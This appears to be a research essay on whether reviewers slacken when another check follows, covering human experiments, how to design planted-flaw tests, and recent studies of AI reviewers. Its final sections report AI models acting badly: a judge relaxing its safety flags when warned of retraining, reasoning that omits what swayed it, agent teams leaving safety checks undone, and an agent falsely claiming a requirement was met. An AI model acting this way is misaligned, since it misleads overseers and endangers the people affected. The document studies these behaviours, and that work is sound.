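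Steven Karau and Kipling Williams proposed a similar account in 1993, the collective effort model. In this model, people work hard in a group if they expect that their effort will improve the group's result and that the result will bring them something they value. Other research that Bertović reviews found less loafing when others could identify or evaluate each person's contribution, and when the task was meaningful or difficult.

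People sometimes work harder in a group than alone to make up for a partner they expect to do badly. Psychologists call this social compensation, and it happens mainly when the result matters to the person. The formula predicts this only if it includes a penalty for exposure, since V × (1 − q) can never exceed V. Bertović lists other possible motives, such as wanting to protect the group from a poor evaluation, or expecting to share the credit for success while blaming the partner for failure.

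### How much slackening cancels the gain

A second reviewer can be worthwhile even if both reviewers try less. If one reviewer working alone catches 80% of flaws, two independent reviewers with that catch rate catch 96%, because both miss a given flaw only 4% of the time. If both catch rates fall to about 55%, both reviewers miss a given flaw about 20% of the time, so the pair catches about 80%, no more than the one reviewer working alone.

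For a reviewer with catch rate p when working alone, the break-even rate is 1 − √(1 − p).

| One reviewer alone | Two at full effort | Break-even rate for each of two | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 29% | 41% |
| 80% | 96% | 55% | 31% |
| 95% | 99.75% | 78% | 18% |

When reviewers are very good, a second one adds little, so a smaller drop in effort would cancel the benefit. If two reviewers who would each find 80% of the flaws alone both found 25% fewer, about the drop in the experiments on simultaneous checking, each would find 60% and the pair would find 84%. The second reviewer would then add 4 percentage points instead of 16.

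The gain from adding a second reviewer disappears only if both reviewers try less. If one still catches 80% of the flaws, the pair catches at least 80%, however little the other does.

If some flaws are hard for everyone, a smaller drop in effort is also enough to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. In the earlier example with 20 easy flaws and 30 hard ones, one reviewer catches 42% and two catch 51%. That gain disappears if both reviewers become 32% less likely to find each flaw. If all the flaws were equally hard, the reviewers would have to become 43% less likely to find each one.

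Larger groups may do worse than small ones. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that posting more guards at American nuclear sites in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, could make the sites less secure. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes Sagan's example, in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. In that example, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

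The same thing happens if reviewers start with a catch rate of 80% and each loses 15 percentage points for every colleague who also checks. Two or three reviewers together catch about 88% of flaws, four catch 82%, and five catch 67%. But the 15-point loss is an assumption. If each reviewer's catch rate stopped falling after the second reviewer joined, adding more would always help.

Sagan also gave two reasons that don't involve laziness. One is common-mode error, in which an added part makes the rest of the system fail, as when a new guard is secretly working for the attackers. The other is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. A developer who expects two reviews might similarly submit a rougher safety case. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two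 of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show what would happen if guards shirked, but experiments are needed to find out whether people actually do.

### People who check at the same time

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's 144 diagnoses against the raw data. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a partner was making the same checks in parallel, and knew that the researchers would evaluate only the team's performance.

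People working alone fully checked 112.3 diagnoses on average, and those with a partner fully checked 84.6, or 25% fewer. The gap grew during the session because people working alone gradually checked more and those with a partner gradually checked less.

Pairs covered an average of 125 diagnoses, counting any that at least one member fully checked, while people working alone covered 112.3. Two people who each checked as much as the solo workers, independently of each other, would have covered about 137, so the pairs kept about half of the possible gain. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, because the difference between 125 and 112.3 was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, since a real improvement of that size could easily fail to reach significance with only 36 participants.

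The automated system never failed during this experiment, so the results show how much people checked but not how much they missed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports later experiments with failures. People with a partner caught 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. Another group with partners expected individual feedback afterwards. They checked and caught about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. The argument predicts this result if being able to trace misses matters.

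People's effort also depends on what they believe about their partner. Bertović describes a 2011 study by Marold in which people monitored an automated system. They put in less effort than solo workers when they heard that their partner was motivated, but more when they heard that the partner might be loafing.

People may be especially likely to loaf on the chemical plant task, because one diligent person could verify almost every diagnosis and a second check was unnecessary if a partner had already made one. A diligent reviewer can still miss a false step in a long safety argument, so a second reading is worth more there. Earlier research also suggests that people loaf less on difficult tasks, where they feel their contribution is needed.

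### Later reviewers

Bertović cites a 1986 survey in which 66% of inspectors who look for hidden defects in materials thought they were unlikely to find anything that an earlier inspector had missed. Practitioners in the chemical industry told Bertović that the second inspection was often just a supervisor reading the first inspector's report. Neither account measures effort, but inspectors who expect to find nothing new have little reason to look hard.

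Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, tested this with planted flaws. According to Bertović, they asked students to check transcripts containing 12 inserted errors. Some students worked alone, and others believed that somebody else would check the same material before or after them. The partner could be another student, a faculty member, a computer, or a student and a faculty member together. Students who checked after a highly reliable partner spent less time and missed more errors, but those who checked after a less reliable partner did not.

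Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey separated the effect of reviewing second from that of seeing the earlier reviewer's results. In two experiments published in 2022, participants checked the quality of simulated chemical products alongside two other tasks. Later reviewers who could not see the earlier results checked as hard as people working alone. Those who saw the results of a highly reliable partner checked much less and missed more defects. They did not put the saved effort into the task that only they were responsible for. Even so, pairs in both experiments found more defects than single reviewers.

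The other tasks may have made it more tempting to try less. Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* by giving people a single task that imitated reading mammograms. They searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them, and had to ignore the letter F. Each image was blurred except where the participant moved a small sharpening window, so the computer could record how long each person searched and how much of each image they examined.

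In the experiment where later reviewers saw marks supposedly made by a partner, they spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for earlier reviewers and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between earlier and later reviewers was significant. The right comparison for social loafing is with people working alone, and it suggests that later reviewers reduced their effort little, if at all.

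The marks came from a script that made no errors in the first 240 images and then missed all nine targets in the last 80. Later reviewers found 3.1 of these nine on average, and people working alone found 3.2. But the script was far more accurate overall than a real first reviewer would have been. Participants who worked first found fewer than half of the targets, and a later reviewer who saw so many misses might have searched harder.

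Another experiment had a similar setup, but its participants found fewer defects when they thought a robot had already checked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students inspect images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, surface scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, and others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, and the other five all appeared in the last quarter of the session. Students who believed the robot had checked found 3.3 of those five on average, and those who worked alone found 4.2.

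Both groups had searched for about the same time and examined about the same amount of each board. The researchers suggest that the students who followed the robot paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a record of the time reviewers spent and the pages they opened would not show that they had paid less attention.

The result is weaker evidence for loafing than it first appears. It is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. More importantly, the students working alone saw defects on about a quarter of the boards throughout, while those who followed the robot had gone through 240 boards without an unmarked defect. The prevalence effect could explain why they missed more of the last five defects, even if sharing the task did not make them less diligent.

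The same problem affects every test with a highly reliable earlier reviewer, who makes the later reviewer's effort less important and also leaves very few flaws to find. In Cymek's experiment, later reviewers raised an average of 0.4 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. This fits later reviewers having a higher threshold for reporting anything new. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a comparison group working alone on images with equally few unmarked targets.

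Bertović tried to make reviewers put in less effort by praising the person who had checked before them. Fifty-five people checked a supposed partner's report on ultrasonic images of metal parts. Some heard that their partner had many years' experience, and others heard nothing about the partner. Bertović meant to insert nine errors in the report, but a later computer check showed that it contained 13: three missed defects, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms.

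The two groups did not differ. Participants in both rated their own performance above the partner's, probably because the report was so poor that nobody believed in the partner's expertise. Bertović saw signs of social compensation, which means working harder to make up for a weak partner, because the participants' final results had fewer misses and false alarms than the report they had received. But anyone who corrects a few errors in a bad report will improve on it. Without people who did the same check under other conditions, we can't tell from the improvement whether anyone worked harder.

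### Earlier reviewers

Conte and Jacobs included people who expected someone else to check after them. Bertović reports that people working alone made fewer errors than those who believed they had a partner, but this comparison groups people who reviewed first with people who reviewed later, so it cannot show whether expecting a later check was enough to make people less careful.

Bertović's other experiment on shared checking tested that. Participants examined 20 ultrasonic images of a copper part for canisters that will hold spent nuclear fuel. The images contained 37 indications, signals strong enough that an inspector has to report them as possible defects. Of the 32 participants, 29 completed the task, mostly trainees in this kind of inspection.

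Each participant did the task twice, once after being told that they were working alone and once after being told that a partner would repeat the inspection. Bertović varied the order and promised that the results would be anonymous. On average, participants missed about one indication in each condition. They gave the wrong size for about five indications when they thought they were working alone and about six when they expected a partner to repeat the inspection. Neither the detection rate nor the sizing rate differed significantly between conditions.

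A null result from 29 people rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Researchers often call an effect small if it is a fifth of a standard deviation, calculated here from the differences between each person's two scores. A test with 29 people would detect an effect of that size less than one time in five, and an effect of half a standard deviation about three times in four.

A modest effect could still matter. If the standard deviation of the difference in misses was 1.5, which is a guess, the 95% interval would have extended to about 0.6 extra misses per person even with a measured difference of zero. Missing 1.6 indications instead of 1 would lower the catch rate only from 97% to 96%, but it would increase the number of missed flaws by more than half.

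The task was also too easy to reveal much. Someone who can find 36 of 37 indications with moderate attention may find just as many after easing off a little. Bertović acknowledges other weaknesses in the design. Participants may have approached both rounds in the same way, especially if they noticed that the images were the same. They may have thought the partner was a classmate, and people tend to work hard for a group they belong to. Trainees may also have wanted to learn the task regardless of what they heard about a partner.

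Cymek's mammogram task was much harder, so it gave people more room to do worse. In one experiment, earlier reviewers knew that the later reviewer would not see their marks and that only the pair's combined performance would count. The earlier reviewers found an average of 4.5 of the nine targets in each set of 80 images, compared with 4.1 for later reviewers and 3.6 for people working alone. If people try less when someone else also checks, the earlier reviewers would be expected to slacken, because another check would follow and nobody would trace their misses.

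In the other experiment, earlier reviewers believed that their partner would see their marks. They found 4.4 of the nine targets, compared with 3.5 for people working alone, and spent 17% longer on each image. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the opposite direction from what loafing would produce.

The published test result for this second experiment implies a 95% interval in which earlier reviewers found between 0.3 fewer and 2.0 more targets per set than people working alone. A loss of 0.3 from 3.5 is about 9%, so the experiment is hard to reconcile with a larger fall in the catch rate. If an earlier reviewer's catch rate fell by 9%, from 80% to about 73%, and the later reviewer's stayed at 80%, the pair would still catch about 95% of flaws.

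This bound comes from 38 people in a laboratory, most of them students, who worked for about an hour and probably felt observed. Cymek suggests that loafing might be greater in ordinary work. A professional who reviews risk reports for years has more opportunity to learn which parts someone else will check, and more competing demands on their time. But professionals also have reputations to protect and usually sign their reports, whereas Bertović's participants were anonymous.

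Consistent with these results, earlier reviewers in Cymek and Manzey's 2022 experiments with a simulated chemical plant did not try less, whether or not their partner saw their results. Overall, the evidence that reviewers try less is stronger for later reviewers than for earlier ones, although later reviewers may miss more flaws partly because the remaining flaws are rare.

### When the later check is automatic

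Professional tennis provides evidence from outside the laboratory. From 2006, many tournaments let players challenge a line call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed. The officials were the first reviewers, making their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result but knowing that a very accurate check might follow.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 tennis matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from after. Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could also score calls that nobody challenged. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the officials' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower once players could challenge. The 95% interval runs from about 2.7 points lower to 0.5 points higher, so any loss of accuracy was probably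 small.

The mix of mistakes changed more than the total number. Officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often for balls up to 20 millimetres inside it. A wrong "out" call is more awkward to reverse because it has already stopped the rally, and the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point. The officials seem to have avoided the mistake that would cause them more trouble.

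Reviewers of documents might respond in the same way. If a later reviewer publicly dismisses weak objections, an earlier one may report only flaws they are sure of. Their catch rate would then fall even though they read just as carefully. An organiser who recorded only catches could mistake this for laziness. If false alarms also fell, that would suggest the reviewer had raised their threshold for reporting a flaw.

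Tennis officials have less reason to slacken than document reviewers do. A successful challenge exposes an official's mistake within seconds, in front of a crowd, which gives the official a strong personal reason to avoid mistakes. A line call also takes only a moment, so an official would save little effort by trying less. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, but the shift in errors remained in a less precise comparison of the same events before and after adoption.

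People may also react differently to an AI check than to a human one. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images, with a bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Some knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and others knew that a graduate student would.

People with the AI grader wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds, compared with 94). Among captions of the same length, theirs were 12% to 21% of a standard deviation worse, depending on who or what graded them. They were nearly twice as likely to use outside tools.

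This experiment tested how workers reacted to a grader, and none of them were searching for flaws. But it suggests that replacing a later human reviewer with an AI could change how the earlier reviewer works, even if the AI catches just as many flaws. The workers seem to have produced more of what they thought the AI would reward. Similarly, a human red team that expected an AI to check its report might list more flaws without finding more of the serious ones.

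### Whether to show later reviewers the earlier findings

Hiding earlier reviewers' results from later ones made little difference to how many targets pairs caught in Cymek's two experiments, even though later reviewers slackened mainly when they could see a reliable partner's results. In the last 80 images, pairs caught 70% of the targets when the later reviewer could not see the earlier marks and 67% when they could. (The researcher formed these pairs afterwards by combining the results of people who had not really worked together.) When the marks were visible, later reviewers spent less time searching and earlier reviewers spent more, so the total search time was about the same.

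Cymek also cites a study of breast screening in the Netherlands, in which pairs of radiologists found slightly more cancers and raised slightly more false alarms when the second did not see the first one's result.

Keeping the findings apart also gives the organiser two separate lists for an overlap estimate. But the later reviewer spends time finding flaws that someone has already reported.

Reviewers who work independently can still compare their findings once both have finished. German nuclear safety standards require this for manual ultrasonic tests of the most important reactor components. An inspector for the plant's owner and one for the authorities each inspect the component without seeing the other's results, then discuss any differences until they largely agree. The comparison shows what each missed, which gives both a reason to be careful. Bertović notes, however, that the two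 inspectors often know each other and have probably both seen the results of the previous inspection.

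## Designing a planted-flaw test for reduced effort

Suppose an organiser plants 20 flaws in a safety case, and a reviewer who knows that an outside auditor will read it next catches 12. The reviewer may have tried less hard because an auditor would follow, but a conscientious reviewer might also catch only 12 if the flaws were hard to find, the deadline short or the subject unfamiliar. To attribute the misses to reduced effort, the organiser would need to know how many flaws the same reviewer would have caught with no auditor to follow.

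Nobody can observe that directly, but a randomised comparison can estimate it. The organiser gives many reviewers the same document with the same planted flaws. A randomly chosen half hear that theirs is the final check, and the rest hear that another reviewer will check after them. Everyone has the same time limit and the same access to data and tools. The flaws are then equally hard for both groups, and skill differs between them only by chance. The quantity of interest is

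catch rate when nobody follows − catch rate when another reviewer follows

If the rates are 80% and 70%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, it must come from what the reviewers heard.

Telling reviewers "Yours is the final check" may suggest that someone has already reviewed the document, and so lead them to assume that the easy flaws are gone. Researchers should therefore tell both groups that nobody has reviewed it yet. A third group that is told nothing about other checks would help show whether one message makes people try less hard than usual or the other makes them try harder.

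The organiser can run the test without lying to the reviewers. For example, a company that can afford a second check on only half of its reports can choose that half at random and tell them the truth.

The planted flaws don't need to resemble real ones as closely for this comparison as they do for Mills's estimate. Suppose reviewers catch real flaws at half the rate of planted ones, whichever message they hear. If their catch rate for planted flaws falls from 80% to 70%, their rate for real flaws falls from 40% to 35%, so both fall by one eighth. But reduced effort may lower the catch rate more for hard flaws than for easy ones, so the planted set should include both. If all the flaws are easy, people can try less hard without missing any more of them, which is one weakness of Bertović's test of earlier inspectors.

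The organiser can also compare how many real flaws each group finds. Both groups read the same document, so the organiser doesn't need to know how many real flaws it contains. If reviewers in one group find 30 on average and those in the other find 24, the second group's catch rate is 20% lower, whatever the total. Planting is still useful because many documents have too few real flaws for a comparison, and somebody has to judge whether each finding that isn't a planted flaw is correct.

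### Other explanations for a gap

Random assignment balances skill only on average. With five reviewers in each group, the three best could easily end up in the same group. The organiser can remove most of this problem by having each person review two documents, one under each message, and comparing that person's two results. Four groups are enough to keep differences between the documents and the order of the reviews from distorting the result.

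| Group | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report A, nobody follows | Report B, another follows |
| 2 | Report B, nobody follows | Report A, another follows |
| 3 | Report A, another follows | Report B, nobody follows |
| 4 | Report B, another follows | Report A, nobody follows |

However, reviewers who hear both messages may guess what the organiser is studying, or carry habits from one round into the next. The first reviews are free of these problems, so the organiser should also analyse them on their own.

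Testing later reviewers is harder because the first check changes which flaws are left to find. In the earlier example with 20 easy flaws (each with a 90% chance of being found) and 30 hard ones (10%), the first reviewer catches 21 of the 50 on average, or 42%. If the authors correct those, 2 easy flaws and 27 hard ones remain. An equally diligent second reviewer catches 4.5 of these 29 on average, or 16%. To avoid mistaking this drop for reduced effort, the organiser should plant fresh flaws before each stage, drawing them at random from a single pool, and compare the catch rates on those alone.

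Planting new flaws between checks can also keep flaws equally rare for each reviewer. If the first check removes 15 of 25 flaws, the organiser can plant 15 more so that the second reviewer also faces 25. The match is only approximate because the organiser doesn't know how many real flaws there are. If later reviewers can see an accurate partner's findings, the comparison group has to work alone on material with equally few flaws left.

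Reviewers may not believe what they are told about whether anyone will check their work. Staff at a company where an auditor always follows will doubt a message that nobody will check after them. Cymek and colleagues tried to make the pairing believable in their chemical plant experiment. They introduced the supposed partners to each other and made them wait for one another to enter a workstation address before starting. Afterwards, they asked participants how far they agreed that they had been solely responsible for the checking task. On a scale from 1 to 4, the median answer was 4 among people working alone and 1.5 among those with a partner.

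Reviewers who don't believe the message shrink the measured effect. If only six in ten believe it, a true gap of 10 percentage points will look like 6, and the organiser will need almost three times as many reviewers to detect it. Dropping the doubters from the analysis could bias the result, because people who doubt the organiser may also be more suspicious readers. It is better to keep all reviewers in their randomly assigned groups and report the share who believed the message alongside the result.

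One group may also catch fewer planted flaws because its reviewers have a higher threshold for reporting, in which case they should raise fewer false alarms too. To check this, the organiser can include some passages that look wrong but are right, and count how many each group flags. If the group that catches fewer flaws raises at least as many false alarms, its reviewers are worse at telling flaws from sound passages, as would happen if they were reading less carefully.

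### Measuring effort directly

Measuring effort directly seems simpler. The organiser could record how long reviewers spend, which appendices and data files they open, and how many calculations they rerun. For a red team, the organiser could record how many prompts the members try and how many tests they run.

These measures can help explain a gap in catches, but they can't replace counting the catches. In *Lean back or lean in?*, students who followed a robot found fewer of the five defects it had left unmarked than students who worked alone did. Yet both groups uncovered, on average, between 87.5% and 92% of each circuit board, sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11, and agreed equally strongly that they had put a lot of effort into the search. Neither the logs nor the questionnaire showed what caused the gap.

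A change can also appear in the logs but not in questionnaire answers. In the chemical plant experiment, people with a partner checked less than people working alone, but did not rate their motivation significantly lower.

The robot study cites an earlier experiment to support the idea that its participants looked without taking much in. In that experiment, people using an automated aid opened the information that would have exposed the aid's error, but they missed the error and afterwards had no idea what the information had been. This suggests that a better way to measure attention in a document review is to choose a few passages the reviewer opened, from the log, and ask afterwards what was in them. Somebody who had a table on the screen for two minutes but can't say what it was about probably didn't check it.

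Less activity isn't always a fault. If reviewers who expect a second check spend a fifth less time and catch just as many flaws, they may only have skipped work that rarely finds any.

### When the test cures what it measures

The hardest problem is that scoring people can make them try harder. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people with a partner did not loaf if they expected individual feedback. A planted-flaw test also scores people individually, so reviewers who know about the scoring may not show the reduced effort that the organiser wants to detect.

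The earlier formula for what a catch is worth shows why. With its first set of numbers, stopping a flaw is worth 10 to someone who works alone and 2 to someone who expects a good later reviewer and doesn't expect anyone to compare the reviewers' lists. If the organiser scores everyone, and a reviewer loses 20 in reputation for each planted flaw they miss, these values rise to 30 and 22. The later check then reduces the reward for being careful by only 27%, compared with 80% without scoring.

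A scored test is therefore more informative when it finds a gap than when it doesn't. If a gap appears even though reviewers know the organiser is scoring them, the slackening is real and probably larger in ordinary work. If no gap appears, either the reviewers don't slacken or the scoring stopped them.

One way round this is to score the reviews without including individual feedback in the exercise. Cymek and colleagues told participants with a partner that only the team's performance would count, while the software logged every action each person took. They explained the deception at the end. People change their behaviour when they expect to be scored, so a silent log should interfere less than an announced one. But reviewers who have consented to planted flaws know they could be scored, and after a debriefing they will expect it next time, so the method probably works best on the first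 attempt.

An organiser could instead promise to report only group results. This doesn't weaken the analysis, because the quantity of interest is a difference between two averages. Code numbers can link each person's two reviews without revealing who wrote them. But even group results may change behaviour. In two experiments, Harkins and Szymanski eliminated loafing by giving people a standard against which the group could judge its own performance. A promise to report the team's catch rate next to last year's, or next to a target, might do the same. The organiser should therefore withhold any benchmark until the study is over.

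The third reply is to accept that scoring may itself reduce slackening, and to keep the test running. *Working Harder or Hardly Working?*, a study of employees, found that people in groups performed worse than people working alone when individual results weren't posted, and better when they were posted publicly. If review teams respond in the same way, permanent scoring could more than make up for any slackening. The drawbacks are that somebody has to keep inventing believable flaws, and that reviewers with a public score have a reason to hunt for the kinds of flaw organisers tend to plant.

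The best reply depends on why the organiser is asking. A company that mainly wants to miss fewer flaws can keep the scoring, and doesn't need to know how much reviewers would have slackened without it. Someone who wants to know whether unscored reviewers elsewhere rely on each other needs the test with coded results and no benchmark.

The organiser can also test whether individual feedback prevents the drop in effort, by varying it along with the later check. Half of the reviewers in each group would expect individual feedback and half would not. If the later check lowers catches only among those who expect no feedback, the organiser has evidence that the check reduces effort and that expecting feedback prevents this. Detecting a difference between two gaps as reliably as a single gap of the same size takes about four times as many reviewers in total.

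### How many reviewers the test needs

Even the simple version is large. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two catch rates and p̄ their average. The number of flaw-reviews needed in each condition, where one flaw-review is one reviewer's chance to catch one planted flaw, is

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the false-positive rate to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power). To tell a rate of 80% from one of 70%, the organiser needs (1.200 + 0.512)² ÷ 0.01, or about 293 flaw-reviews in each condition.

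Each reviewer checks a document with ten planted flaws, and the ten results are not independent, because a good reviewer tends to catch more of the flaws than a poor one. If they were independent, 293 flaw-reviews per condition would be enough, which is about 30 reviewers. If the correlation between any two results from the same person is 0.1, the required number goes up by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to 557 flaw-reviews. The organiser then needs 56 reviewers in each condition, or 112 altogether.

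| Catch rate when another check follows, if it is otherwise 80% | Flaw-reviews per condition, if independent | Reviewers per condition, with ten flaws each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81 | 16 |
| 70% | 293 | 56 |
| 73% | 575 | 110 |
| 75% | 1,094 | 208 |

The first row matches the 25% drop in the experiments where people check at the same time. Cymek's mammogram experiment suggests that reviewers who go first lose probably no more than about 9% of their catches, which would lower a catch rate of 80% to 73%. A test needs 220 people to detect an effect that small.

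Planting more flaws per person reduces the number of reviewers needed, but only up to a point. With 20 flaws each, 43 reviewers per condition would be enough to tell 80% from 70%, but at least about 30 would be needed however many flaws each person received.

Having each person review under both messages reduces the number of people needed far more. If the correlation of 0.1 comes entirely from stable skill, which affects a person's two reviews equally, the test needs 27 people instead of 112. If half of it comes from something that changes between the two reviews, such as tiredness, the number rises to about 41. Both figures assume that the later check affects everybody by the same amount. If some people reduce their effort a lot and others not at all, the test needs more people.

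Teams that review AI systems are much smaller than this. Six people reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, and each side of the sandbagging game had three or four. If an organiser split six reviewers into two groups of three and gave each person ten planted flaws, the test would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of flaws found. If all six worked under both messages, the chance would be about one in five.

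Qualified participants are scarce in other specialised fields too. When Bertović designed the experiments on inspecting canisters for spent nuclear fuel, only two or three people were qualified in each inspection method. Most participants were therefore trainees, who may respond to a later check differently from experts.

A small team could collect enough data over time. If six people each did about nine reviews with ten planted flaws, split between the two messages, they would supply as much data as the 27 people doing two each. However, the result would describe only those six people, and they would know the routine well by the ninth review. Several companies could also pool their results if they used the same messages and scored the flaws the same way.

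### Whether AI reviewers slacken

Using AI reviewers avoids the shortage of human ones. An organiser can run the same model on the same document under both messages, and the model won't tire or remember the first run. Suppose a model catches 15% of the planted flaws only when told that no one will review after it, and a different 5% only when told that another reviewer will, so that its catch rate is 10 percentage points lower when it expects another reviewer. Detecting this difference takes about 155 different flaws, each reviewed once under each message, or 310 runs.

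No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI reviewers search less for planted flaws when they expect a later check. The closest is a small comparison in *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026), where an AI checker of software changes blocked 41% of runs when it worked alone and 30% when it was part of a chain of checkers. With about 60 runs in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25), and the paper estimates that it would take about 300 to determine whether it is real.

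*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested a message close to the one needed here, but on a different task. Three models had to find an identification code by following a chain of three facts through about 500 tokens of distracting log entries, with a wrong code suggested at the start. In one condition, the models read that a named AI auditor would evaluate their answer and correct any errors. Each model did this with background text from each of three benchmarks. In eight of the nine combinations, accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%.

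That one collapse is hard to interpret, because the same model barely changed with the other two kinds of background text. The eight small changes are also only limited evidence of steady effort, because several combinations started at or near 100% accuracy, so a model could have worked less carefully without making more mistakes. Larger drops came when the models read that two or more auditors had already agreed on the wrong code. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 23% in one such case, but the message gave the model a wrong answer to go along with, so the drop may reflect conformity more than reduced effort.

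There is stronger evidence that agents do less when they share a job. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026), Claude models built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal in the instructions. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

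Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one agent as safety lead usually helped, and combining a safety lead with a written safety specification helped most reliably.

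This resembles people leaving a job to each other, but it isn't quite social loafing, because each coding agent had its own module and nobody had asked it to check the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible for an agent. The experiment therefore shows that agents can leave a check undone when none of them is assigned it, which is different from two agents each doing a shared check less thoroughly. The result also varied by task. In a second test, on recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

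A drop in output per agent isn't by itself evidence of reduced effort. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that the returns from adding language models to a debate diminished much faster than those from adding people to a group. It attributes this to overlap among the models' answers and explicitly makes no claim of social loafing.

It is also unclear whether a language model has a reason to save effort, since, unlike a person, it gains no free time by skipping an appendix. Attempts to change models' effort with incentives have had mixed results. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on 60 tasks was 3.3 percentage points lower when they were told that their bonus and "continued employment" depended on success. The difference is well within chance (p = 0.62), though 60 tasks are too few to exclude a modest effect. *Motivation in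 Large Language Models* (2026) found that encouraging and discouraging prompts changed how motivated models reported being, and that reported motivation was strongly correlated with effort and performance. Part of that correlation may exist because models report more motivation for tasks they are good at.

Training can lead a model to reduce its effort even when the prompt gives it no reason to. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied two agents trained with a reward for their joint final answer. One agent planned and the other carried out the reasoning. The reasoning agent ended up contributing little, often copying or summarising the planner's words or leaving its turn blank. The researchers traced this partly to a term in the training formula that favoured conversations with fewer turns. An instruction to avoid trivial replies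 raised the pair's score on a set of mathematics problems only from 74.4 to 75.6, while changes to the training raised it to 78.4. If a developer trained two AI reviewers together and rewarded them for their joint report, one might learn to leave the work to the other.

The test for AI reviewers needs the same safeguards as the one for people, starting with a count of false alarms. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) provide a good template in *Context Over Content*. They had three language models judge 1,520 AI-written answers as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, which differed only in a short message about what the scores would mean for the model being judged. When the message was a warning that low-scoring models would be retrained, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, flagged 32.7% of the subtly harmful answers to one set of requests, down from 38.7%.

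It also wrongly flagged fewer of the safe answers, 7.3% instead of 10.0%. By the signal detection formulas, sensitivity is about 1.0 both times, while the threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.95. The judge had begun to flag answers less readily, but was no worse at telling harmful answers from safe ones. Someone who counted only the harmful answers it caught might have concluded that it was reading less carefully.

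The model's written reasoning may not show the influence of a message either. A version of DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop in that set, from 33.1% to 23.3%, after a message said that models with high scores would go to millions of users. A keyword search of all of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences described in any of the messages.

Telling an AI reviewer about a later check could also change what it reports rather than how hard it looks. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents that read that a human auditor reviewed their chat channel posted twice as often about their own tasks, mostly to report a faulty test. They seem to have treated the auditor as someone to inform. An AI reviewer that expects a colleague to check after it might likewise report more tentative doubts, and so catch more flaws but also raise more false alarms.

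Logs of an AI reviewer's activity have the same limits as logs of a person's. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared coding agents at different effort settings and found that higher settings led to more self-checking but not reliably to better results. In one case, the high-effort run reported that its output met a numerical requirement when it didn't, while the low-effort run passed. If an AI reviewer ran half as many tests when it expected a later check, its developer would have reason to look closer, but would need the planted flaws to tell whether it had missed more.
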